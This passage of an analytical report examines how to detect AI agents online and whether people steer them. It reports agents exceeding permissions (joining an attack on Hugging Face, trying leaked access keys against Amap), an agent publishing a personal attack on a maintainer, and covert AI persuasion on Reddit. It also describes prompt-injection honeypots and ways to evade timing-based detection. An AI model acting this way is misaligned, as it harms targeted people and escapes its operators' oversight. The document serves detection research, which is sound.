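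The discoveries provide less support for the idea that an agent is operating with nobody in charge. They show that agents can find ways around restrictions and pass information to one another, which such an agent might need to do. But the wiki agents had an operator, and they abruptly stopped posting the day after the operator's employees apparently first visited the site. The volunteers were also looking for messages on public pages. An agent that rented a server and paid its bills might never post any, so the volunteers' failure to find such an agent should barely lower the probability that one exists.

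The wiki agents did nothing that required a secret model far stronger than any known one. They struggled with timed questions about public statistics and copied one another's answers. OpenAI kept the episode from the public for months, but several people then talked to Reuters, and outsiders found the evidence anyway. A project large enough to build a far stronger model would involve many more people who could talk. The lack of credible leaks is therefore better evidence against such a model than the volunteers' failed searches are against an agent with nobody in charge. However, it can't rule out a model that is only a few months ahead.

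The evidence for a hidden AI with its own aims is much weaker than the strange behaviour might suggest. The researchers on collusion.wiki concluded that the agents communicated "primarily to help them succeed at their task". METR (2026) found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. That is alarming, and it is excellent evidence for the second claim. But agents trained to get high scores could do all of this whether or not another AI was secretly pursuing its own goals.

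The likelihood ratio for the fifth claim should still be a little above one, because agents that conceal their work have one of the abilities a hidden AI would need, and the long delays show that people can miss such behaviour. If the sceptic again starts at 10%, a ratio of 1.5 raises her estimate to about 14%, and a ratio of 3 raises it to 25%. Both ratios are judgements rather than measurements, and 10% is a generous starting point for a claim that requires so much to be true at once. If she starts at 0.1%, even a ratio of 3 raises her estimate to only 0.3%.

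## How can one tell a language-model agent from an ordinary script?

A site owner can use her control over what visitors read to help identify them, though the DseWiki moderator never did this. A language model takes in the wording of a page and may change its next step because of it, while a script looks only for what its author told it to find.

A script that copies the unemployment rate from the second row of a table will keep copying the old figure even if the statistics office adds a sentence above the table saying that a corrected figure is on another page. An agent will probably open the other page. A person would too, so a full test needs a second part to separate agents from people.

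### Palisade's decoy server

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, ran a test with both parts in 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes it. LLM stands for large language model, and a honeypot is a decoy computer or page set up to attract and record intruders. Palisade's imitated a badly protected server that accepts remote logins. The researchers ran it at 10 IP addresses in various countries, pointed sensitive-looking domain names at it, and got it listed on search engines that hackers use to find targets.

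Palisade put prompt injections in the decoy's text to target the intruders. A prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it and may treat it as an instruction. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and doesn't always distinguish between them. Criminals use the same technique to hijack other people's agents.

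Reworr and Volkov first tried several injections on hacking agents they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Telling an agent to ignore its previous instructions worked less well than showing it a note that looked like an important message from its user and asked for one small thing before the agent continued. Requests for an agent to reveal its instructions succeeded less often, so the decoy made them only after an intruder had obeyed an easier request.

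The welcome text shown at login included a note asking the "LLM" to enter a meaningless command, cat8193. Similar notes appeared in files and in the output of common commands. One version also required a key, the name of the first US president, so a program that merely repeated any command it found would fail. If the intruder entered the command with "Washington", the server reported success and prompted it to write a poem about its original purpose and goals, which might reveal an agent's task.

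The second part of the test measured response time. Palisade's own agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read a note and type an answer. Reworr and Volkov called a session a "potential" AI agent if it followed an injected instruction, and a "confirmed" one if it also responded quickly.

Speed doesn't separate agents from scripts, since most of the bots that attacked the decoy also replied in under 1.7 seconds. A quick reply suggests only that the attacker isn't a person, while the evidence against a script is that the attacker followed the note.

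In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the note, though it never revealed its instructions. Another also followed the note but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

Those figures are from January 2025. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has data into December 2025 and shows 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 potential agents came from seven IP addresses. Two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of the 14, and if one intruder used both, there may have been as few as six intruders.

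If the dashboard continues the paper's count, the decoy flagged about one attempt in 1.0 million in the first three months and one in 1.4 million after that. With so few flags, the difference is not meaningful. Hacking agents could also have become more common during 2025 without raising the rate, if newer models were better at ignoring the notes.

### Eight flags in eight million attempts

Anyone who applies a test eight million times should expect some mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the thing sought that a test nevertheless flags. Suppose that Palisade's was one in a million, which would be superb for most tests. The expected number of false alarms is then

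$$8{,}130{,}731 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 8.1.$$

When a detector looks for something very rare, false alarms can easily match or outnumber true detections. This is known as the base-rate problem. False alarms can even account for every apparent detection of an agent when no agent has visited.

Let $b$ be the share of attempts that come from agents, $s$ the chance that the test flags an agent, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

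$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose that one attempt in a million comes from an agent and that the test catches half of the attempts that do. Let $f$ be the share of other attempts that the test wrongly flags. A third of the flags are correct if $f$ is one in a million, and 98% are if it is one in a hundred million. The reliability of a flag therefore depends heavily on $f$, which Reworr and Volkov did not measure. They say that the method needs larger experiments. Measuring $f$ directly would be laborious. By the rule of three, showing that it is below one in a hundred million would take about 300 million attempts known not to come from agents, with no flags among them.

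The rate for scripts is still probably far below one in a million. To trigger a flag, a script would have to send cat8193, which means nothing to an ordinary server, and in one version add "Washington". Attack scripts mostly send the same commands to every machine they reach, rather than random text. The eight million attempts are not independent chances for error. On the later dashboard, one address accounts for 156,368 attempts, and a fixed script that ignored the note on its first visit would ignore it on all the others.

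People are the more likely source of false alarms. A curious intruder can read the note and type the answer to see what happens. Palisade published the command and the key, so anyone who has read the paper can do the same. Nobody knows how many people visited, but 800 would be enough to produce eight flags if one in a hundred typed the answer.

The timing check is meant to remove these people, but the figure of eight includes every session that followed an injection, even the slow ones. The two-stage test is therefore a better answer to the base-rate objection than that figure. Three of the 14 later flags passed both stages, and these are good candidates for real agents. The only other obvious explanation for them is a script that somebody wrote in advance to send the published answer, perhaps as a prank or to test the decoy. The other 11 could be slow agents or curious people, and we can't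 tell which from the counts.

### The agents that wrote back

Agents that look up public statistics have no reason to log in to a decoy server. In October 2026 the Swarmchasers, the volunteers who had looked for more traces of the wiki agents, found a way to test agents of this kind while they ran.

Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that the volunteers were monitoring urlquery.net, the scanning service whose public records had exposed months of activity by OpenAI's agents. From 28 September they saw a stream of attempts to get data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The attempts sought the share of Amap's users who used each entrance to parks, museums, hospitals and zoos. One attempt showed that 71% of visitors to Chengdu Zoo used the north gate.

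When Amap blocked the agents, they tried other routes, including access keys left in public code. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 recorded attempts, most of which failed or returned nothing useful. The volunteers found no evidence that any of them had breached Amap's main safeguards.

The requests already looked like the work of agents. According to Infobae, they contained 428 different pieces of code for essentially one job, whereas the author of a script normally writes one program and reuses it. The visitors also varied their requests in more than 1,100 ways to avoid stored copies of pages, but this is much weaker evidence, because a script can do the same by adding a random number to every request.

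The volunteers published a preliminary report on 4 October, six days after the first attempt they recorded. The delay was far shorter than for DseWiki. They had called the agents a "fleet", meaning many agents doing the same kind of task in parallel with no sign of communication between them. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a translation of a New York Times article, reports that the agents then began using the word too. Some of them had apparently come across the report while looking for answers about Amap.

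So the volunteers hid text in the report where most people would not see it but a program reading the page would receive it. The text directed agents to an inbox where they could ask for help. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* says the text also contained false claims, such as that the service had already helped other agents get information. Rowan Howard-Jones, the independent researcher who set up the inbox, found about 10 messages the next day. Fat Tail Daily, an investment newsletter and so not an ideal source, puts the total at 33 emails.

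The hidden text included questions for agents about which model they were, what their task was and who operated them. Some answered and some refused. One agent described its task but withheld details of its system on security grounds. Another thanked the volunteers after confirming that six place labels matched its own results. Dylan Freedman, the New York Times reporter, asked about the fleet's motives and got a reply in Chinese about an hour later. The sender described itself as a single assistant answering a factual question for a user and denied taking part in any coordinated action.

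A fixed script could not have written these messages, but a person could have, since the report was public and anyone who inspected the page could find the hidden text. Two facts make a hoax unlikely. The details in the messages about the services the agents had tried matched what the volunteers had observed, although a careful hoaxer could have taken some of them from the preliminary report. The messages also stopped on 8 October, the day of the last recorded activity, and a person close to Tencent, the Chinese technology company, confirmed that the experiment had ended.

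The volunteers had suspected Tencent from early on. The agents left their results in public inboxes on another website, and the volunteers traced all 17 of the inboxes they inspected to Tencent's cloud servers in Hong Kong, though anyone can rent such a server. A better clue was that the agents' direct requests passed through an intermediary named hysandbox-ats, since Tencent uses "HY" as an abbreviation for Hunyuan, its family of models. Before Tencent commented, NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* pointed out that the link rested on IP addresses, that name and anonymous sources.

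On 16 October, Tencent's Hunyuan unit wrote on X that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, and that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", as quoted in TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*. It denied that the activity came from Hunyuan models and said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. The admission makes the operator's identity about as certain as it was for DseWiki. Outsiders haven't seen the agents' instructions, so they have to rely more on Tencent's word "unintended" to judge whether the agents exceeded their permission.

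It is much less clear which model was running. Several messages named Anthropic's Claude, but the volunteers thought the agents' code looked more like that of Hunyuan or GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Of the two, only GLM would fit Tencent's statement. When the volunteers asked Hy3, one of the Hunyuan models, what it was, it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 tries, or 81%. Even if the real Claude always gives its own name, it would give that answer only about 1.24 times as often as Hy3, so the answer is almost worthless as evidence. The volunteers favor the explanation that the messages named Claude because Tencent had given the agents the standard instructions from Anthropic's programming tool, which tell the model to call itself Claude Code.

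### Traps that offer something

Palisade used its notes to ask an agent to do something irrelevant to its task, and developers increasingly train models to refuse such requests. The volunteers' hidden text was also an injection, but they used it to offer help with the task the agent already had, which an agent may accept even if it is good at ignoring irrelevant requests.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes traps that don't use prompt injection. In one, a fake service offers keys and passwords for a set of substations, but the visitor must first state which model it runs on, write a short explanation with each request, and wait while the service deliberately delays a reply. These conditions look like ordinary bureaucracy, so a cautious agent has no strange order to reject.

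The explanations differ in wording and organisation from model to model, so the researchers compare them with samples from known models. The delay shows how long the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and passes it the results, waits on a slow request. Some harnesses give up sooner than others.

To measure how informative a condition is, Pasquini and colleagues use the total variation distance. Suppose two kinds of visitor give the response $x$ with probabilities $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$. The distance is

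$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P(x) - Q(x)\right|,$$

and they average it over all pairs of agent configurations. It is 0 if both kinds respond identically and 1 if their responses never overlap. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible guess from one response is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. A script and an agent may request a home page in exactly the same way, in which case a site owner can do no better than toss a coin. If she asks for a written explanation, a script whose author didn't foresee the question sends nothing sensible, and $\delta$ is close to 1.

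In tests on two traps, the method identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a separate test with four harnesses, it identified the right one in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents running on six models to give a false name, the stated names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped to identify the models.

These percentages are for identifying which agent is visiting, so they don't apply when a site owner doesn't yet know whether her visitor is an agent. A classifier that has to choose among 15 models will choose one even if a person wrote the text.

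### Which mistakes to expect

The test produces false negatives when real agents ignore injected text or recognise a decoy and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hacking agent identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues about what to look for, and in 19% when they didn't. These misses make every count of agents too low. They also distort comparisons over time, since a decoy that keeps the same injected text for two years may record fewer agents in the second year even if more visited.

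Scripts that call a language model for a single step cause false positives. For example, an attack script might log in, send the welcome text to a model with the question "what should I type?", enter the answer and then run its usual list of commands. The model might follow Palisade's note, and the session could pass both stages within 1.7 seconds. Yet the script's author fixed the order of events, so the program isn't an agent. A longer test would help. If it had several steps, and the right action at each one depended on what the visitor had just found, a script with one call to a model would pass the first step and fail the next.

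A session can also follow the injection because a person is copying the server's text into a chatbot and pasting back its answer. The timing check would usually catch this, but it would also reject some real agents. Palisade set its threshold with GPT-4o, and a model that reasons at length before answering can easily take longer than 1.7 seconds, as can an agent that waits for someone's approval. An operator can also add a delay, though the agent will then attack fewer machines. A site owner who relaxes the limit to catch slow agents will mistake more people using chatbots for agents. Regular posting times over days or weeks may be a better guide than any single reply.

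Where a decoy is placed can also make the overall count misleading, even if every visitor is labelled correctly. Palisade's server recorded only those who tried to break into it, so one potential agent per million attempts is a rate for attacks on machines that look easy to break into. Even a perfect test on that server would have missed the wiki agents and Tencent's, which had no reason to log in. Reworr and Volkov add that attackers with better-protected targets may use more sophisticated methods, which their decoy would not record.

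The rate also depends on how much scripted traffic there is. If the number of scripted attacks doubles, the share of agents roughly halves, even though the number of agents hasn't changed. The same number of agents would make up a much larger share of the traffic on a site that few scripts visit, so Palisade's figures could be far too low for an old wiki or a statistics page.

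## How can one tell whether a person is steering an agent?

A site owner who has established that a visitor is an agent still doesn't know whether a person is choosing its steps. Readers of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had this problem from the day it opened in late January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. The site soon had posts about machine consciousness, a religion devoted to crustaceans, and manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and many people assumed that the agents had come up with all this unprompted.

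A post can come from a real agent and still be a person's idea, because the owner can tell the agent what to write. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists several reasons to suspect human involvement in Moltbook posts. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. 404 Media, a news site, found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

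So people could easily have been behind the famous posts. Li looked at when each account posted to find out which accounts people were prompting.

### A four-hour rhythm

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, called its heartbeat. The site instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit, an agent reads what is new and decides whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, but an owner can disrupt that pattern by telling it to post immediately.

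Li measures the rhythm with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare accounts that post at different rates. An account that posts exactly every four hours and one that posts exactly every 24 hours both score 0.

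Two hypothetical accounts each post six times in 20 hours. The first follows its heartbeat, with gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The second belongs to a man who prompts his agent three times late one evening and three times the following afternoon, which leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 18.7, 0.3 and 0.5 hours. Both accounts have a mean gap of four hours, but the standard deviation is 0.14 hours for the first and 7.35 hours for the second, so their coefficients of variation are 0.04 and 1.84.

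Li classes an account as autonomous if its coefficient is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and unclear if it is in between. The data covered 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over 14 days, but only 9,838 accounts had the minimum of five posts that Li required. Of those, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li therefore identified fewer than one in ten of the 55,932 accounts as human-influenced.

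The upper threshold is sensible. Suppose an unsteered agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random fraction $q$ of its visits. Over a long period, its coefficient is $\sqrt{1-q}$. If it posts on half its visits, it scores 0.71 and falls in the unclear group. However rarely it posts, random skipping won't push its long-run score above 1. A higher score means the posts come in clusters, which could reflect a person's bursts of attention or an agent that sometimes posts several times in one visit.

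The lower threshold is harder to interpret. The accounts Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour cycle allows only six visits a day. Several posts per visit would have made the gaps uneven and raised the coefficient. Many of these accounts therefore probably ran on a faster timer, which could have belonged to an ordinary script. A low coefficient is good evidence that a timer triggers the posts, but it doesn't show who decides what they contain.

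### What the shutdown tested

Li had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, and so could not check the method directly. The main check came from an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the exposed database, and when it returned on 3 February it had cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to log their agents back in. An owner who prompts an agent every day should notice the logout sooner than one who has left it to run by itself.

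Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts had attentive people behind them. But elsewhere in the paper, Li gives the overall share as 54.8%, which makes the contrast smaller, and says that heartbeat agents resumed before human operators did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart. Li warns that errors may remain because the study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

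Another problem with using the shutdown as a test is that it may have produced some of the irregularity it was supposed to help explain. It left a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after it, and the only gaps Li describes removing are those shorter than one second. If the long gap stayed in the data, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight would have a coefficient of 1.02 with a 44-hour gap, or 1.56 with a 68-hour one. Li would have classed it as human-influenced either way. Accounts that came back quickly would often have this gap, while accounts that first posted later would not.

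Li's most quoted finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Li could classify the first author of only four of them. Three of these, including the authors who started the consciousness posts and the crustacean religion, had irregular timing, and the fourth was in the unclear group. But since only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none of them about 51% of the time:

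$$(1 - 0.153)^4 \approx 0.51.$$

Li also points out that the themes became rarer after the restart, as they would if people had to keep prompting them. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% of the total to 4.0%. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions to agents, fell more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%, so a theme can evidently fade for reasons other than a lack of prompting. The manifestos against humanity support Li's argument better, since they fell about sevenfold, though they were under half a percent of posts to begin with.

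It is still reasonable to suspect that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous, but the open database and the fake screenshots are better grounds for this than the timing. Long and Huang (2026) use Li's idea more cautiously in *Manufactured Authenticity*, a study of nearly a million cryptocurrency tokens. They treat regular timing as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior" and don't claim that it identifies who or what was acting.

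### Comparing autonomous and human-directed behaviour

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger and colleagues propose a more general way to compare the two explanations. They write the probability of a behaviour as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta).$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour an observer sees, such as an account answering a message at four in the morning. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the observable circumstances, including the task, the time of day and the tools available, and $\theta$ stands for whatever the observer can't see that determines how the system behaves. The formula comes from work by Voudouris and colleagues on testing AI systems before release, in which researchers keep the system the same, change its circumstances and see how its behaviour changes. Someone watching an agent on the open internet usually can't run such experiments, so she has to judge how probable the behaviour would be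 in the existing circumstances if the agent were autonomous, and how probable if a person were directing it.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p(v \mid \pi, \theta_{\text{autonomous}})}{p(v \mid \pi, \theta_{\text{human-directed}})}.$$

Suppose an unsteered agent answers night-time messages within a minute 90% of the time, while an owner who has to approve every answer would manage this only 5% of the time. A quick answer at night then favours autonomy by 18 to 1. If the owner works night shifts, he might manage it 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.25. If he instead gave the agent a general instruction that afternoon and went to bed, a quick answer is just as likely as it would be without him, so the ratio is 1 and the answer is no evidence either way. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the circumstances and on what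 kind of human direction the observer is considering.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking at three kinds of behaviour, the first of which is timing. An autonomous agent can work around the clock and take thousands of actions without pausing, whereas a person directing an AI tends to give a command, wait for the result, then give another. All three experts they interviewed about the framework doubted that timing would be a reliable sign. One said that attackers have long randomised the timing of their software because defenders learned to look for unnaturally even gaps. Another expected an AI that was trying to hide to work in the daytime and stop at night. The third thought that an agent with plenty of time might work through a job in ordinary steps and look human without trying to.

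The second kind is how an agent makes decisions. Bollinger and colleagues expect a person using AI to take a fairly direct path to a goal, and an autonomous agent to explore more and correct itself as it goes. Their experts saw almost no difference in single steps, such as the response to a blocked connection, but thought a whole sequence might reveal more. Human attackers often buy stolen passwords or tools from other criminals, while an AI might do every stage itself or do something bizarre. One expert described an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository, which he thought no rational human attacker would do.

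The experts trusted the third kind, output, the most. They expected an autonomous AI to do far more than its task required. For example, an AI disguising a program might scramble all the code, while a person might scramble one function and rename a few variables. They also thought it suspicious if somebody used the skills of a national intelligence agency for something trivial.

These would be useful signs that an AI did the work, but they are much less useful for telling whether a person was directing it, because an agent is no less thorough when it is following instructions. If a person tells an agent to disguise a program, it may well scramble all the code too. The experts were mostly comparing AIs with human attackers, who get tired and have other things to do. To detect steering, an observer would need to know how a steered agent's output differs from an unsteered one's, and the interviews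 contain little about that. One expert also doubted that human and AI activity could be clearly separated.

Nobody had tested the framework on real data when Bollinger and colleagues published it in June 2026. They checked it through reasoning and the three interviews, and they say it needs revisiting once there is evidence from real incidents. Such evidence was scarce partly because security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face could provide a test if OpenAI let outsiders compare what its agents did with a record of what its staff told them to do.

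### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 crabby-rathbun, an account belonging to an agent named MJ Rathbun, proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, recognised the code as AI-generated and rejected it. The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally.

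People quickly described the attack as the agent's own doing. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that the agent was running on OpenClaw and was "autonomous enough" to answer a rejection with a blog post. A week later, in *Malicious AI* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier passed on Shambaugh's summary, which said the agent had acted "autonomously". In the first comment on that post, a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know this without seeing the prompt. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, more cautiously listed the case as alleged and the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

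Shambaugh looked for evidence in the agent's timing. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the case, reports that the agent worked on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, though he said it was unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

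Bollinger and colleagues' formula shows that his caution was right. Here $v$ is the 59 hours of activity, including the attack, and $\pi$ includes the fact that OpenClaw can run on a schedule. If a person had been doing everything by hand, $v$ would be nearly impossible. If nobody had intervened, it would be quite likely, but it would be about as likely if the operator had sent one message in the eighth hour telling the agent to retaliate, and then left it to carry on. The timing therefore hardly helps show whether the agent retaliated on its own or was told to, which is what people most wanted to know.

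Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when its operator was awake. But the agent was often responding to other people, and he thought the result mostly reflected when American users were online.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The Shamblog reports in the next post of the series that the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, write a blog about its work and set its own scheduled reminders for almost everything. The operator claimed to have sent only replies of five to ten words after that, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the complaints that followed only by telling the agent to act more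 professionally.

The operator also published the file that described the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right. It also contained an instruction not to be obnoxious, which the attack arguably broke. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so either a person or the agent may have written them.

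Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. To support the last possibility, he cited Li's study as estimating that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots, though he added that the figure might include people who were only prompting their agents. The citation overstates Li's finding that 54.8% of the classifiable accounts had irregular timing.

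Much of his evidence for the first explanation shows only that an AI wrote the text. The research and writing were too fast for a person, the post contained obviously invented facts, and its style was unlike the operator's, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. All of this would also be true if the operator had told the agent to attack Shambaugh. The agent's later behaviour is better evidence. It published an apology and attacked nobody else, which would be surprising if the operator wanted to cause trouble. The operator also had little reason to expect the post to attract so much attention.

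On the other side, the operator was anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time and had a clear incentive to play down any involvement. The personality file might not be genuine. A reader of Shambaugh's blog, signing as Évelyne, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts for the agent to have acted alone. This difference is weak evidence, because an agent might also change its tone after a rejection, but it offers information that timing can't.

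The operator's messages to the agent would probably show whether the operator was steering it, but outsiders have not seen them. The companies that supplied the models could have parts of the record, although the operator switched between several providers so that none of them would have all of it. Shambaugh knows the case well and his 75% estimate is sensible, but he has no way to check it.

Five weeks after the operator's account appeared, the AI researcher David Krueger used the case as the first example in his commentary *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). He presented it as proof that AIs were already turning against people and did not mention the operator. The agent may well have chosen the attack itself, which would be worrying enough. But a person was still in charge of the agent, since by the operator's own account, the operator could send it instructions throughout and had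 encouraged it to deal with criticism on its own.

### Schedulers, random delays and instructions written in advance

A person can easily make steered activity look regular. The man with the second invented account could write all six posts in one evening and have a scheduler publish them four hours apart. The account's coefficient would fall from 1.84 to 0, and Li's method would class it as autonomous. The scheduler would maintain this rhythm automatically, although Li argues that keeping it up takes sustained effort. Li also argues that the content might still give the person away, but in Li's data the signs of human involvement in the content had no significant association with the timing.

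Posts written in advance can't respond to anything that happens later, so an observer could leave questions for the account at random hours and see whether its next scheduled posts answer them. If the account gave relevant answers every four hours for several days and nights, no single person could be writing them all. That would be much better evidence than regular timing alone, though it still couldn't rule out a team working in shifts.

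Making an unsteered agent look human is equally easy. Its operator can add a random wait before each post with about one line of code. If the waits follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for random events, the coefficient will be about 1, and a more uneven distribution can raise it as high as the operator likes. Few owners on Moltbook had any reason to do this, so timing may work fairly well there. It will be least useful against an operator or agent that is trying to avoid detection. An agent can also pick up a human rhythm by accident if it mostly replies to people, as MJ Rathbun did.

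The third objection is that timing can't show who set an agent's aim, since a person may write the instructions once and then leave. Suppose an owner tells her agent to found a religion and recruit followers, then goes on holiday for two weeks. The agent posts about the religion every four hours. A timing test would correctly classify it as unsteered while she is away, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent thought of the religion. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly from a high coefficient that a person chose the content. An owner who types "post something" whenever he is bored gives his account a high coefficient, even though the model chooses every word.

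An agent's behaviour is most useful for showing how much a person could have been doing. If an agent takes 500 steps in ten minutes, each depending on the result of the one before, nobody read and approved them all, because they would have had only 1.2 seconds for each. If it works for 59 hours without a break, one person did not approve every step. If its behaviour changes suddenly when a person starts paying attention, somebody probably intervened, as apparently happened on DseWiki.

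None of this can rule out a person's involvement in a particular decision. The message "you respond, dont ask me" is five words long, and a person could have ordered the attack on Shambaugh in a message just as short without changing the agent's timing.

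## How would one measure AI influence on what people write and believe?

AI can influence people without breaking into systems or exceeding its permissions. If a chatbot's answers leave a woman slightly less sure of her views on rent control, the logs will show nothing unusual, and she may not notice the change herself. Researchers could detect such an effect only by comparing many people who used the chatbot with many similar people who didn't.

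To claim that an AI influenced people is to claim that they would have written or believed something different without it. Let $Y_1$ be the share of people who hold some opinion while the system is in use, and $Y_0$ the share who would hold it if the system were absent. The influence is then

$$Y_1 - Y_0.$$

A survey can measure $Y_1$, but researchers need a stand-in for $Y_0$ because the same people can't have and lack the system at the same time.

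This test applies whether people use AI covertly to persuade others, AI changes language or opinion as a side effect, or an AI system pushes people in a direction that neither its developer nor its users chose. But a good stand-in is much easier to find in some of these cases than in others.

### Arguing with strangers on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, so the forum has a ready-made measure of persuasion.

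The researchers described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the model saw only the post. For a personalised reply, it also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

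The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The draft covers 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the researchers excluded posts no longer on the forum. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time.

The comparison between types of AI reply is sound because posts were randomly assigned to them. Training the model on the forum's successful comments apparently made it less persuasive, and using personal details made no detectable difference. The comparison with people is weaker because posts weren't randomly assigned to people or machines. The human figure also averages all direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly addressed this by ranking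 individual users, and the personalised replies did better than 99% of them.

The experiment also had no control group of posts without AI comments. Some posters who gave the AI a delta might have given one to a person instead, so we can't tell from the draft how many posters changed their minds because of AI. A delta also doesn't show what the poster believed a month later.

The draft states that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The moderators told them it had on 26 April 2025, at least 147 days after the experiment began. But users may have had suspicions that they didn't voice. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), reassured users that the forum's Rule 3 didn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified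 most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, though it didn't know about the experiment.

The main ethical objection was that nobody had consented. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The ethics committee at the researchers' university had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that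 the users had consented.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

The false identities also complicate the measurement. A poster may have been persuaded by a supposed rape survivor's experience rather than by the quality of the argument, and a person telling the same lie might have been just as persuasive. The reported rates combine the effect of the claimed identity with that of the argument.

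### Campaigns with people behind them

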